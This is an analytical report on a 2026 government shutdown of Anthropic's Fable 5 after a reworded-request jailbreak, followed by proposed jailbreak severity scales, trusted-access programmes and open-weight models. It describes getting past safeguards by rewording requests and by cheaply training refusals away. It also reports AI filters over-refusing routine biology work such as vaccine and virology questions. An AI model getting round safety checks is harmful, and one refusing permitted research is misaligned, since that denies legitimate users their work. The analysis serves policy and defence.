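But the invented example assumed that the rewording always takes off exactly 10 points. Real jailbreaks aren't so regular, and a trick that works on harmless requests may work on worse ones after some refinement. A breach of the margin is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the system is vulnerable too. To find out, a tester would have to try the same trick on requests that Fable should never answer.

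### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's report isn't public, but Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security. She described the experiment in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused their request to look for security problems but did much the same work when they reworded it. They then turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs, working manually in several steps.

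Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, even the small and older Claude Haiku 4.5. So anyone who wanted this help could already get it elsewhere. This is Anthropic's best argument, and anyone with the report could easily check it by running the same comparison.

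Moussouris agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask, that the model was meant to answer such questions, and that the government's reaction "seems way out of line" with the report. Anthropic chose to show her the report, so her view may not be typical of experts, but she gave it under her own name, unlike the officials who defended the order to Axios. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* reported that several other security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the measures.

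Anthropic's account changed between its two statements. The 12 June statement mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and the exploit demonstration first appeared in the 30 June statement. Anthropic's own classification treats writing exploits as high-risk dual use, which Fable is supposed to block. The jailbreak therefore seems to have got past the margin at least once and produced the kind of output the margin is meant to guard against. Anthropic nevertheless described everything the technique produced as routine defensive work.

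Much of the disagreement comes from this ambiguity. Within two days of its release, Fable complied with a type of request that Anthropic had promised it would refuse, but a much weaker model would have given the same information to anyone who asked. Anthropic thinks only the consequences matter, not the type of request. That seems right for deciding whether this particular jailbreak was dangerous, but an official can still learn something from the type of request about how well the safeguards work.

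### The officials' case

People close to the administration described the same finding differently to Axios, saying Amazon had reached portions of the Mythos model that posed a threat to national security. They also criticized Anthropic's response, and one source accused the company of "lack of seriousness". That source said the government would never have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the report as an isolated case. CNAS also says the directive was issued because the company failed to fix the jailbreak and disable the model at once, and notes that the administration described its informant as a "highly credible trusted partner".

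An official who received such a warning on a Thursday night would have had good reason to take it seriously. Mythos was unusually good at breaking into systems, and Fable was Mythos with safeguards. Amazon knows a great deal about security and had a financial reason to keep quiet, so its warning was credible. If the technique had given access to the full model, attackers could have used it for as long as Fable stayed online. Anthropic said there was nothing to worry about, but a great deal of its revenue depended on the launch.

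That would justify an urgent investigation, perhaps a short pause. It doesn't explain why the government ordered an indefinite shutdown without giving Anthropic its evidence in writing. The decisive question was whether weaker models could do the same thing, and testers could probably have answered it within a day. CNAS wants a standing process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity before anyone chose a response.

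Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying, arguing that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release any model. In June 2026, according to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a mathematical proof that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompting attack. The proof supports Anthropic's argument. Every model will have some jailbreak, so finding one can't by itself justify a recall.

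The administration's standard was narrower. An official told Axios that other models aren't national security threats because they fall below the level Mythos set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. On this view, a flaw in the safeguards matters more when it exposes more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic could accept that principle and still argue that this flaw exposed nothing dangerous. It had already accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

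One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", because no company would want to cross the White House again. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* suggests that the affair frightened OpenAI into holding GPT-5.6 back from the public and releasing it in stages. Techzine is inferring OpenAI's motive, but the timing fits, since the limited release on 26 June came while Fable was still offline.

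### How Fable came back

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the negotiations. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic to let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. He credited the company with progress over the previous two weeks and noted its commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for testing the security of AI models. Of the letter's reported contents, that commitment comes closest to a condition.

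Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable's return depended on its safeguards. This makes sense if the government was concerned about who could use the model's abilities, since Mythos 5 went to known organisations and Fable to anybody with an account.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through may contain information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. If the classifier let through one attempt in 100 and each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 69 tries for an even chance of getting one through, which a computer program could make in minutes. The 99% figure also covers only the technique Amazon reported, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. But if Anthropic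 is right that the technique never produced anything dangerous, the attempts that get through hardly matter.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and promised to refine it. The announcement gives no figure for these extra false alarms, so outsiders can't weigh them against the 99%. If Moussouris is right, the government's intervention mostly protected against a technique that was already harmless, while making Fable less useful to programmers.

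CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the government had just treated as a national emergency. Confirmation from CAISI itself would be valuable, but the Center for AI Safety says that officials reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. Resilient Cyber credits CAISI with independently verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic claimed only that CAISI had tested the safeguards and thought highly of them.

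The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote on X that his team had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. The word "approve" was striking because the review process President Trump had set up by executive order that month was voluntary. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, after nearly three weeks offline.

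Anthropic announced several commitments to the government on the day the controls ended, some of them extensions of work it was already doing:

- It will give designated agencies expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the tests.
- It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the repairs for independent testing.
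- It will set up teams for joint research and supply a significant amount of computing power.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

None of these gives the government a formal veto over a release, but SecureBio notes that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose its restrictions. A company that has lost its main product for three weeks will probably pay close attention to what officials say about the next one, regardless of what it has formally promised.

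In July, FAR.AI tested Fable along with three rivals, using more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques in various combinations. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts against each model, in fields that included biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the results:

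| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |

These results support Anthropic's claim that Fable's safeguards were strong, although FAR.AI tested the model after the repair and used only techniques that defenders could already have studied. They also show that the government's action depended little on the strength of safeguards alone. It had shut down one of the two best-protected models in the group, while two others stayed on sale with safeguards that a hobbyist could afford to defeat. An official could defend this by pointing to Mythos's greater abilities in cybersecurity. That defence is weaker for biology, where a less capable model might still give a beginner dangerous help.

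### The draft severity scale

Both sides might have reacted more calmly if they had agreed beforehand on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

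A jailbreak gets a score on four criteria:

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It gives expert-level results, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works at the first or second try |
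| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The scores add up to a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous it is. Reviewers may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, if no repair was likely soon, or if someone could combine the jailbreak with another weakness.

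Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off the model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4. A demonstration of how to attack a database, of the kind found in common tutorials, rates CJS-0.

Anthropic was much less specific about what should follow from a score. It promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the lower levels, its announcement says only that the response will depend on the level, and gives no deadlines. The scale also doesn't specify when a government should restrict a model, though Anthropic cited the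 lack of such a standard as one of its reasons for drafting the scale.

### Scoring the Amazon finding twice

The scale rates Amazon's jailbreak very differently depending on whose description is used. The officials never discussed how much effort the technique took, so the entry for ease in their column is based on Moussouris's description.

| Criterion | Anthropic's account | Officials' account |
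|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: weaker models did the same | High: it reached dangerous parts of Mythos |
| Breadth | Not needed | Uncertain: it reached "portions" of the model |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not needed | Fairly low: it took several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Not needed | Low while the report was confidential |
| Result | CJS-0 | Perhaps CJS-2, with room to raise it |

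The whole difference comes from capability gain. Under the scale, this is a factual question of whether existing tools can do the same. Anthropic checked, and on the evidence it published, its score of zero is correct. To defend a higher score, the officials would have to name something that Fable did for Amazon and that no widely available model could do. They may have known of something, but nobody has said so publicly.

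If the scale had existed on 12 June, both sides would at least have known which test to run before arguing further. It wouldn't have shown whether the same jailbreak could be extended to worse requests, because it rates what a jailbreak has been shown to do. It also doesn't cover the complaint that Anthropic was overconfident, which may reasonably matter to a government deciding how far to trust a company's reassurances.

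On 11 June, the technique was in a confidential report. By late June, critics of the shutdown had published the researchers' wording to show how innocent it was, and anybody could copy it. This increase in discoverability would have made the jailbreak considerably more severe on the officials' account, but it made no difference on Anthropic's because the scoring had already stopped.

### A baseline that moves

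Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had discovered the flaw just before then, the discovery would have been enormously valuable to attackers. The same discovery today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw.

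This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to repair first. But the severity scale has no fixed baseline like those developers use for biological uplift. If a developer with poor safeguards releases a model as capable as Mythos, similar jailbreaks of Anthropic's models will then score zero, even though the overall danger will have risen.

The scale could also reward slow repairs. A jailbreak that scores high in June may score zero by December, even if the developer has done nothing, because competitors' models have caught up. A low score therefore shouldn't be used as proof that a model is safe to release. But this doesn't justify abandoning the moving baseline, since there is little point in urgently fixing a jailbreak when attackers can get the same help from another model.

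### Who should keep the score

Anthropic wrote the scale after a dispute over its own model and designed it so that its position in that dispute scores zero. That doesn't make the design wrong, since most experts would want to measure capability gain first. But Techzine describes the company as trying to write a rulebook for the entire industry, and its partners also have conflicts of interest. Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, invests in Anthropic, and Google and Microsoft sell their own AI models.

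Resilient Cyber compares this to software companies rating the seriousness of their own flaws, and would rather give the work to an independent body, preferably OWASP, a security organisation that has been developing a scoring system for AI weaknesses in general. The author acknowledges that he is a founding member of the scoring project. Anthropic is also a founding member, and other members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency and several of Anthropic's competitors.

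His more practical criticism is that Anthropic's scale gives a jailbreak the same score whether the model answers customers' questions or controls a company's computers, though the second case is more dangerous. Security teams had the same problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 and which Anthropic took as its model. For years US agencies used CVSS scores to decide what to repair first, even though the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. The federal cybersecurity agency has since replaced that approach with one that considers such facts.

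CNAS proposes its own severity scale, which the government would run. The government would rate a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, how dangerous the resulting answers are, how many people could obtain the technique, and whether it still works when the model carries out a long task as an agent. Anthropic's scale lacks the last criterion. CNAS also ties severity to a range of responses, from repairing the jailbreak to checking users' identities to cutting off public access. Amazon's finding would probably still rate low for danger, because CNAS, like Anthropic, gives little weight to abilities that are already available.

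A scale for rating jailbreaks is useful only if people report jailbreaks to someone who can score them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI, an organisation that finds jailbreaks. Anthropic has opened a programme for reports about Fable on HackerOne, a platform where researchers submit security flaws. Amazon had little need for such a programme because it could call both Anthropic and the White House, but a graduate student with a more serious jailbreak might need one.

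The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published the latest form of the idea in November 2026 as version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though it found no confirmation that Anthropic, one of the Forum's founders, helped write it. The framework uses nearly the same four criteria, each scored from zero to three. A jailbreak scores three for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable of cyberattacks as a version without safeguards, and three for scope if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack.

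The Forum says a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, only that ordinary security practices should deal with it. In the new framework, the capability gain score also limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the final rating. This gives even more weight to the one criterion on which the two sides disagreed. The Amazon finding would again get a zero for capability gain on Anthropic's account, but might get a three on the officials' account. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

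## Who may use a model without the usual refusals

In 2026, safeguards on Anthropic's Claude hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Hantaviruses live in rodents and can kill people who catch them. The outbreak was probably the one aboard the cruise ship Hondius, which Bloomberg Government's *CDC Takes Back Seat as Hantavirus Tests US Health Response* (2026) covered in May.

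Digital Trends covers the episode in one sentence and doesn't report which requests Claude blocked, how long the CDC's trouble lasted or how it ended.

Anonymous posts by ordinary users suggest what may have happened. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a user called pell describes asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The safety filters paused the chat and gave pell the option of continuing with the older Sonnet 4. In a new session, pell could ask about the virus itself, but the vaccine question triggered the filter again. Another user ran into a filter when asking for a model of how hantavirus might spread in the United States. If the CDC's staff met the same filters, they could still have continued at once with a weaker model, though the switch would have been annoying and, in an outbreak, possibly harmful.

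The CDC is about as easy to vet as any organization that works in biology, but a filter that checks only the text of a request can't verify that the CDC sent it.

### What a stricter filter costs

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests about biology, ten of them malicious. A classifier blocks 99% of malicious requests and 2% of harmless ones. On average, one malicious request gets through for every ten million biology requests. The classifier also blocks about 20,000 harmless requests per million, or roughly 2,000 for each malicious one it stops.

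The developer can move the cut-off, the danger score at which the classifier blocks a request. With the same invented traffic, the results might look like this:

| Cut-off | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Malicious requests let through, per million | Harmless requests blocked, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 0.2% | 1 | 2,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 2% | 0.1 | 20,000 |
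| Strict | 99.9% | 10% | 0.01 | 100,000 |

Moving from the lenient cut-off to the middle one adds about 20,000 wrong refusals for each extra malicious request stopped, and moving from the middle one to the strict one adds about 890,000. A better classifier would improve the results at every cut-off, but the developer would still have to choose a cut-off.

Testing can measure the percentages, but it can't show which row is right. Nobody knows how many requests in a million are malicious. If 100 were, rather than ten, the strict cut-off would cause only about 89,000 wrong refusals for each extra malicious request it caught. Nobody knows how often a successful request would lead to an attack either, and the harm from a wrong refusal varies widely. A student who rewords a question loses a minute, while a vaccine team might lose days it can't spare. Even someone who knew all of this would have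 to decide how much lost research to accept for a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe.

Companies handle refusals differently. OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't say no too often (The Decoder). Anthropic's Fable 5 passes most biology questions to an older model, and a visible notification appears when it does, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's users still complain of too many refusals. On the company's forum, csernab wrote in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* that since GPT-5.6 the warnings had interrupted even debugging and literature searches. In another thread, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan described asking whether the acidity inside cells changes while a virus multiplies in them. The system withheld the answer, and the virologist blamed the words "virus"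 and "replication". Nobody has verified these posts, and people whose questions were answered had no reason to write. But OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

### BioSecBench-Refusal

The BioSecBench-Refusal benchmark tested whether models refuse the right requests. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes its 107 tasks for AI agents, which 14 specialists wrote. Of these, 61 were routine analyses adapted from published papers, and the other 46 were fictional scenarios that looked like real research but concealed a biological hazard. LatchBio ran all the tasks on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent.

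Agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the tasks with concealed hazards, depending on the combination. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hazardous work, which is worse than refusing at random.

Most refusals came from the provider's filters, before the task reached the model. The filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks meant for GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused only 4%. LatchBio thinks the filters react to wording, because the routine tasks contained many terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion". The filters could miss a hazard hidden in a file describing a protein's structure.

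Across the combinations, the two refusal rates rose and fell together closely, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect). So the models differed mainly in strictness, and much less in how well they could tell dangerous tasks from routine ones. In the invented example, they would be different rows of the same table. Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest on both kinds of task.

LatchBio also asked the agents to judge whether someone should accept a task, without doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%, and LatchBio suggests that more reasoning may improve the assessment. Its figures support this less strongly, because in one set-up GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the routine tasks when asked to judge them, five times the share it refused when asked to do them. The extra reasoning may mostly have made it more cautious. LatchBio calls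 these estimates preliminary because the filters left few tasks for the models to judge.

The people behind the study have an interest in fewer refusals. LatchBio makes software for biologists and is an outside tester for xAI, the maker of Grok. LatchBio's partners on the study were three people at American Wetware, including Patrick Boyle, whom LatchBio quotes as saying that using frontier AI for bioengineering is a daily experience "of frustration". But Jens Kuhn, the bioweapons specialist who had told the Times that chatbots could help skilled attackers, was among the experts who wrote tasks or shaped the project. The study also reports the missed hazards, which a company interested only in fewer refusals could have left out because they are an argument for better safeguards.

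The study's design is a bigger reason for caution than its funding or partners. The specialists wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine tasks were full of them, so a filter that looks for such words would do badly. The result is still worrying, because real virologists use those words and a careful attacker would avoid them. But it doesn't show that a typical biology question has a 40% chance of refusal, or that clumsy attackers get through as often as clever ones.

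### Vetting the person who asks

With trusted access, the developer also knows who sent a request, which the request itself may not show. In the invented example, suppose verified laboratories send half of the million requests but, on average, 0.1 of the ten malicious ones. The developer gives these laboratories the lenient cut-off and keeps everyone else on the middle one. Wrong refusals fall from 20,000 to about 11,000, while the malicious requests that get through rise only from 0.1 to 0.109 per million.

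How many malicious requests get through depends on how well laboratories are vetted. If verified laboratories sent half of the malicious requests, about 0.55 per million would get through, more than five times as many as before.

An attacker can have a real job at a real institute. In one of the cases of possible misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, a user had asked in May for help with a grant application. According to Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, the project would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and the user was affiliated with a military research institute. Such a person could presumably provide an institutional email address and a list of publications. A vetter would have to find out what the institute does with its results, which is much harder to check than whether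 it exists.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's published terms are detailed enough to compare its programmes with one another:

| Programme | Who may apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a legitimate biological purpose | OpenAI's main models, for approved biology work |
| GPT-Rosalind | Institutions whose research has a clear public benefit | OpenAI's most capable model for life-science research |
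| Daybreak Blue | Individual adults, businesses and governments | Fewer cybersecurity refusals on several models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses and other organisations | Fewer cybersecurity refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and specialised cyber models |

Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation provides proof of identity and a purpose that fits its mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public-health work and supervised teaching. The organisation also lists its controls against misuse by staff, including a named person who oversees access to the programme, and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse. OpenAI therefore leaves part of the monitoring to the organisation, which knows its employees better but may be reluctant to report them.

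GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI launched in April 2026, has similar requirements. OpenAI first offered it to selected business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The person who submits the application also goes through a government ID check, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. OpenAI argues in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that frontier AI should give defenders against biological threats an advantage, and that vetting is the way to get the technology to them.

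Approval loosens the limits without removing them: the models still refuse to help with weaponisation, and OpenAI keeps monitoring for abuse.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, now called Daybreak, is open to many more people. It started in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. An individual who wants the Blue tier needs a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key to sign in, so that a thief can't take over the account with a stolen password. The Red tier is for organisations, and the most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval. The reduced refusals are off until the user turns them on for a request. Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to their own customers.

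The difference between cybersecurity and biology makes some sense, because a defender can test an attack on their own computer and repair the damage, while nobody can recall a biological virus after it escapes. But independent biologists have nowhere to apply, while an independent security researcher can buy a security key and start applying.

### What happens to a refused applicant

OpenAI decides each application itself, and its biology terms describe no way to appeal a rejection. An institution that does not get GPT-Rosalind "may be eligible for future access". The terms also let OpenAI suspend a customer's access "in its sole discretion", without a refund.

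An applicant for cybersecurity access can submit another verification if the system offers one. If that also fails, OpenAI says its support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. But around July 2026, a support reply in the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* ruled out any "retries or appeals". The user who received it thought the software was at fault, because the page kept inviting another attempt. By contrast, someone whose whole account OpenAI has suspended can fill in an appeal form, according to *Billing and account appeal help*.

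OpenAI has made at least one such mistake. It found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue users and apologised. It then asked them to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee that they would regain access. Secrecy about the checks makes it harder for criminals to learn how to pass them, but it also stops honest applicants from finding out what an error was and correcting it.

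People who can't apply are in a worse position. The virologist in Taiwan pays for a personal account because the university has no budget for one and no institutional account to apply through. A researcher in Brazil wrote in the same thread that scientists outside the major centres already have less equipment and computing power, and that AI could have narrowed the gap. A doctoral student in the United States, who had already given OpenAI identification, proposed checking individuals every year using their transcripts, grants and publications.

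The student's proposal seems workable, at least for people with a public record of research. It wouldn't have caught the applicant from the military institute, but a check that only institutions can pass wouldn't have either.

Researchers without access can still rephrase or report a request that was blocked by mistake. In *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, OpenAI suggests trying again with a narrower question and leaving out unnecessary procedural detail, which is little help to a biologist whose question is about the procedure. OpenAI also asks for details of clearly harmless requests that are repeatedly blocked. These reports should help it improve the filter, but it does not promise a decision on each case.

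### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The Irish Times reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also vet users who want advanced capabilities and monitor how accounts behave. It gives no entry requirements for either company's programme and doesn't mention appeals. At Google DeepMind, a team under Dawn Bloxwich investigates suspicious activity across the company's models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that the sciences would need trusted access like that in cybersecurity. He pointed out that drug companies routinely handle dangerous biological material under their own protocols, which AI companies could "piggyback on". This would save a great deal of work, because the drug companies already train and supervise their staff, but it would help Pfizer long before it helped the virologist in Taiwan.

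Anthropic can also reduce a user's access based on its monitoring. Leong reports that the company has banned accounts, blocked networks that disguise a user's location, and restricted suspicious accounts to older and less capable models. It also shared its findings with governments and industry partners. But restricting one account or model works only if the user can't easily get another. When Claude refused to help with the chikungunya application, the user hid their location and tried less restricted models.

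### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic went furthest in restricting access with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It released the model only to companies selected under Project Glasswing, saying that criminals could misuse the model's hacking ability if everyone had it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that month that about 40 organisations were getting access, while OpenAI was adding tiers for any defender who could pass its checks.

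A security engineer at a small firm can try to qualify for access under OpenAI's approach, but under Anthropic's has to rely on one of the selected companies to find and fix the flaws in the software the firm uses. Anthropic's approach may protect more people than giving the engineer the model would, if the selected companies run much of the world's critical software. But a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program could need the model most urgently and still not be selected.

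Whether such a tight restriction was justified depends on how dangerous the model was. According to Axios, Anthropic warned that the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to be released widely. If so, the restriction gave the selected companies time to fix their software before attackers had an equally good tool.

Such a head start lasts only until another developer offers a comparable model to everyone. Anthropic itself released Fable 5 to the public after only two months, with stronger safeguards.

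After the June shutdown, the successor, Mythos 5, returned only for US organisations that federal officials had approved, Newsday reported. Foreign organisations could not qualify, however good their security.

### A common access standard

These programmes now require different things from different people, which is one argument for a common standard. The American doctoral student's laboratory uses Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and would have to satisfy three companies to use all of them fully. The arrangement also helps attackers, who can apply to another company if one rejects them. With shared rules, a laboratory could prove its identity and purpose once, and a body outside the companies could hear appeals.

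Competition is another argument for rules that apply to every developer. A diabetes researcher complained on OpenAI's forum that GPT-6 Astra ran an extra safety check on every turn, and planned to go back to Claude. The researcher in Brazil was also thinking of cancelling a subscription. A company that refuses more than its rivals loses customers like these, while the benefit of its caution goes mostly to people who aren't its customers. Common rules would remove much of the temptation to be the least strict.

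Kevin Esvelt, the MIT geneticist, would put more information behind such a barrier. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* describes a demonstration he gave for the White House in 2023. He had asked ChatGPT for help assembling a pathogen that could kill huge numbers of people, then had a colleague carry the unassembled components into a meeting in test tubes. The demonstration showed that materials and advice can both reach the wrong person. But if companies restrict more biology, more scientists with honest purposes will need approval, and the decision about who gets it will matter more.

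Whoever runs the standard would then choose who may do some kinds of science with the best tools. One researcher on OpenAI's forum already complains that "biology is being monopolized". Companies have reason to favour large customers with compliance departments, and governments have reason to favour their own citizens, as the American terms for Mythos 5 did. Governments already decide which laboratories may hold the most dangerous pathogens, but those licences cover a short list of organisms, while people ask chatbots about all of biology, including ideas no official has considered yet.

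But companies already make these choices, under terms they write and can change. So the objection is more a reason to design a standard carefully than to keep the present arrangement. A standard could at least require written reasons for decisions, let individuals apply, and let them appeal.

A common standard would also mean that one wrong decision could shut a researcher out of every leading model at once. Today, a virologist turned away by OpenAI can go to another company, as the one in Taiwan was preparing to do. The people who run the standard would need to correct mistakes within days, because a researcher can't wait for a yearly review during an outbreak.

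## Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove

Trusted access works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers and can turn people away. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files, run them and alter them, so a user whom OpenAI and Anthropic have rejected can use such a model without anyone's approval. The developer still decides whether the safeguards are good enough, but only once, when it publishes the files.

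### What a developer gives up

Anthropic took Fable 5 away from users all over the world within hours of the government's order. If it had published the weights, the same order would have left every downloaded copy running. A developer of an open-weight model has few ways to act on a warning that comes after release:

| Response to a warning | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the safeguards | For all users at once | In a new version, which users may ignore |
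| Watch for misuse and ban accounts | On all traffic | Only on the developer's own hosted service |
| Make the model refuse | With trained refusals and classifiers | Only until a user removes them |
| Withdraw the model | Within hours | Impossible once people have copies |

The same is true of specialised AI tools for biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that the makers of those tools often publish the weights by default, without deliberately assessing the risk.

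Copies also spread quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) counts more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

Trained refusals are part of the weights, and further training can undo them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor a reason to do this, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. But users without the skill can use a model that somebody else has already altered. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a term for models without refusals, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

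Righetti argues for tolerating a few months of higher risk while the evidence is still uncertain. That argument is weaker for open-weight models, because a company can't tighten the safeguards after it publishes the weights. The company therefore needs much stronger evidence of safety beforehand.

### Capable models and cheap tampering

Steph Guerra and colleagues at RAND recently tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks. In an interview on RAND's website, Guerra said the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". In her view, many capable actors could get a strong model and remove its refusals. She didn't name the models or say how much removing the safeguards cost. She also gave no scores, so "comparable" could mean a gap of one percentage point or ten.

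OpenAI tested its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

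*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. That model is old and small by current standards. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* says that removing refusals from a frontier-sized model is less certain to work and often makes the model worse. This doesn't necessarily contradict Guerra, since tampering can be cheap and still damage the model. An attacker would probably accept slight damage to get a model that doesn't refuse.

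With some open-weight models, users hardly need to remove safeguards. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the tasks when the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested it on offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity test. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in ability.

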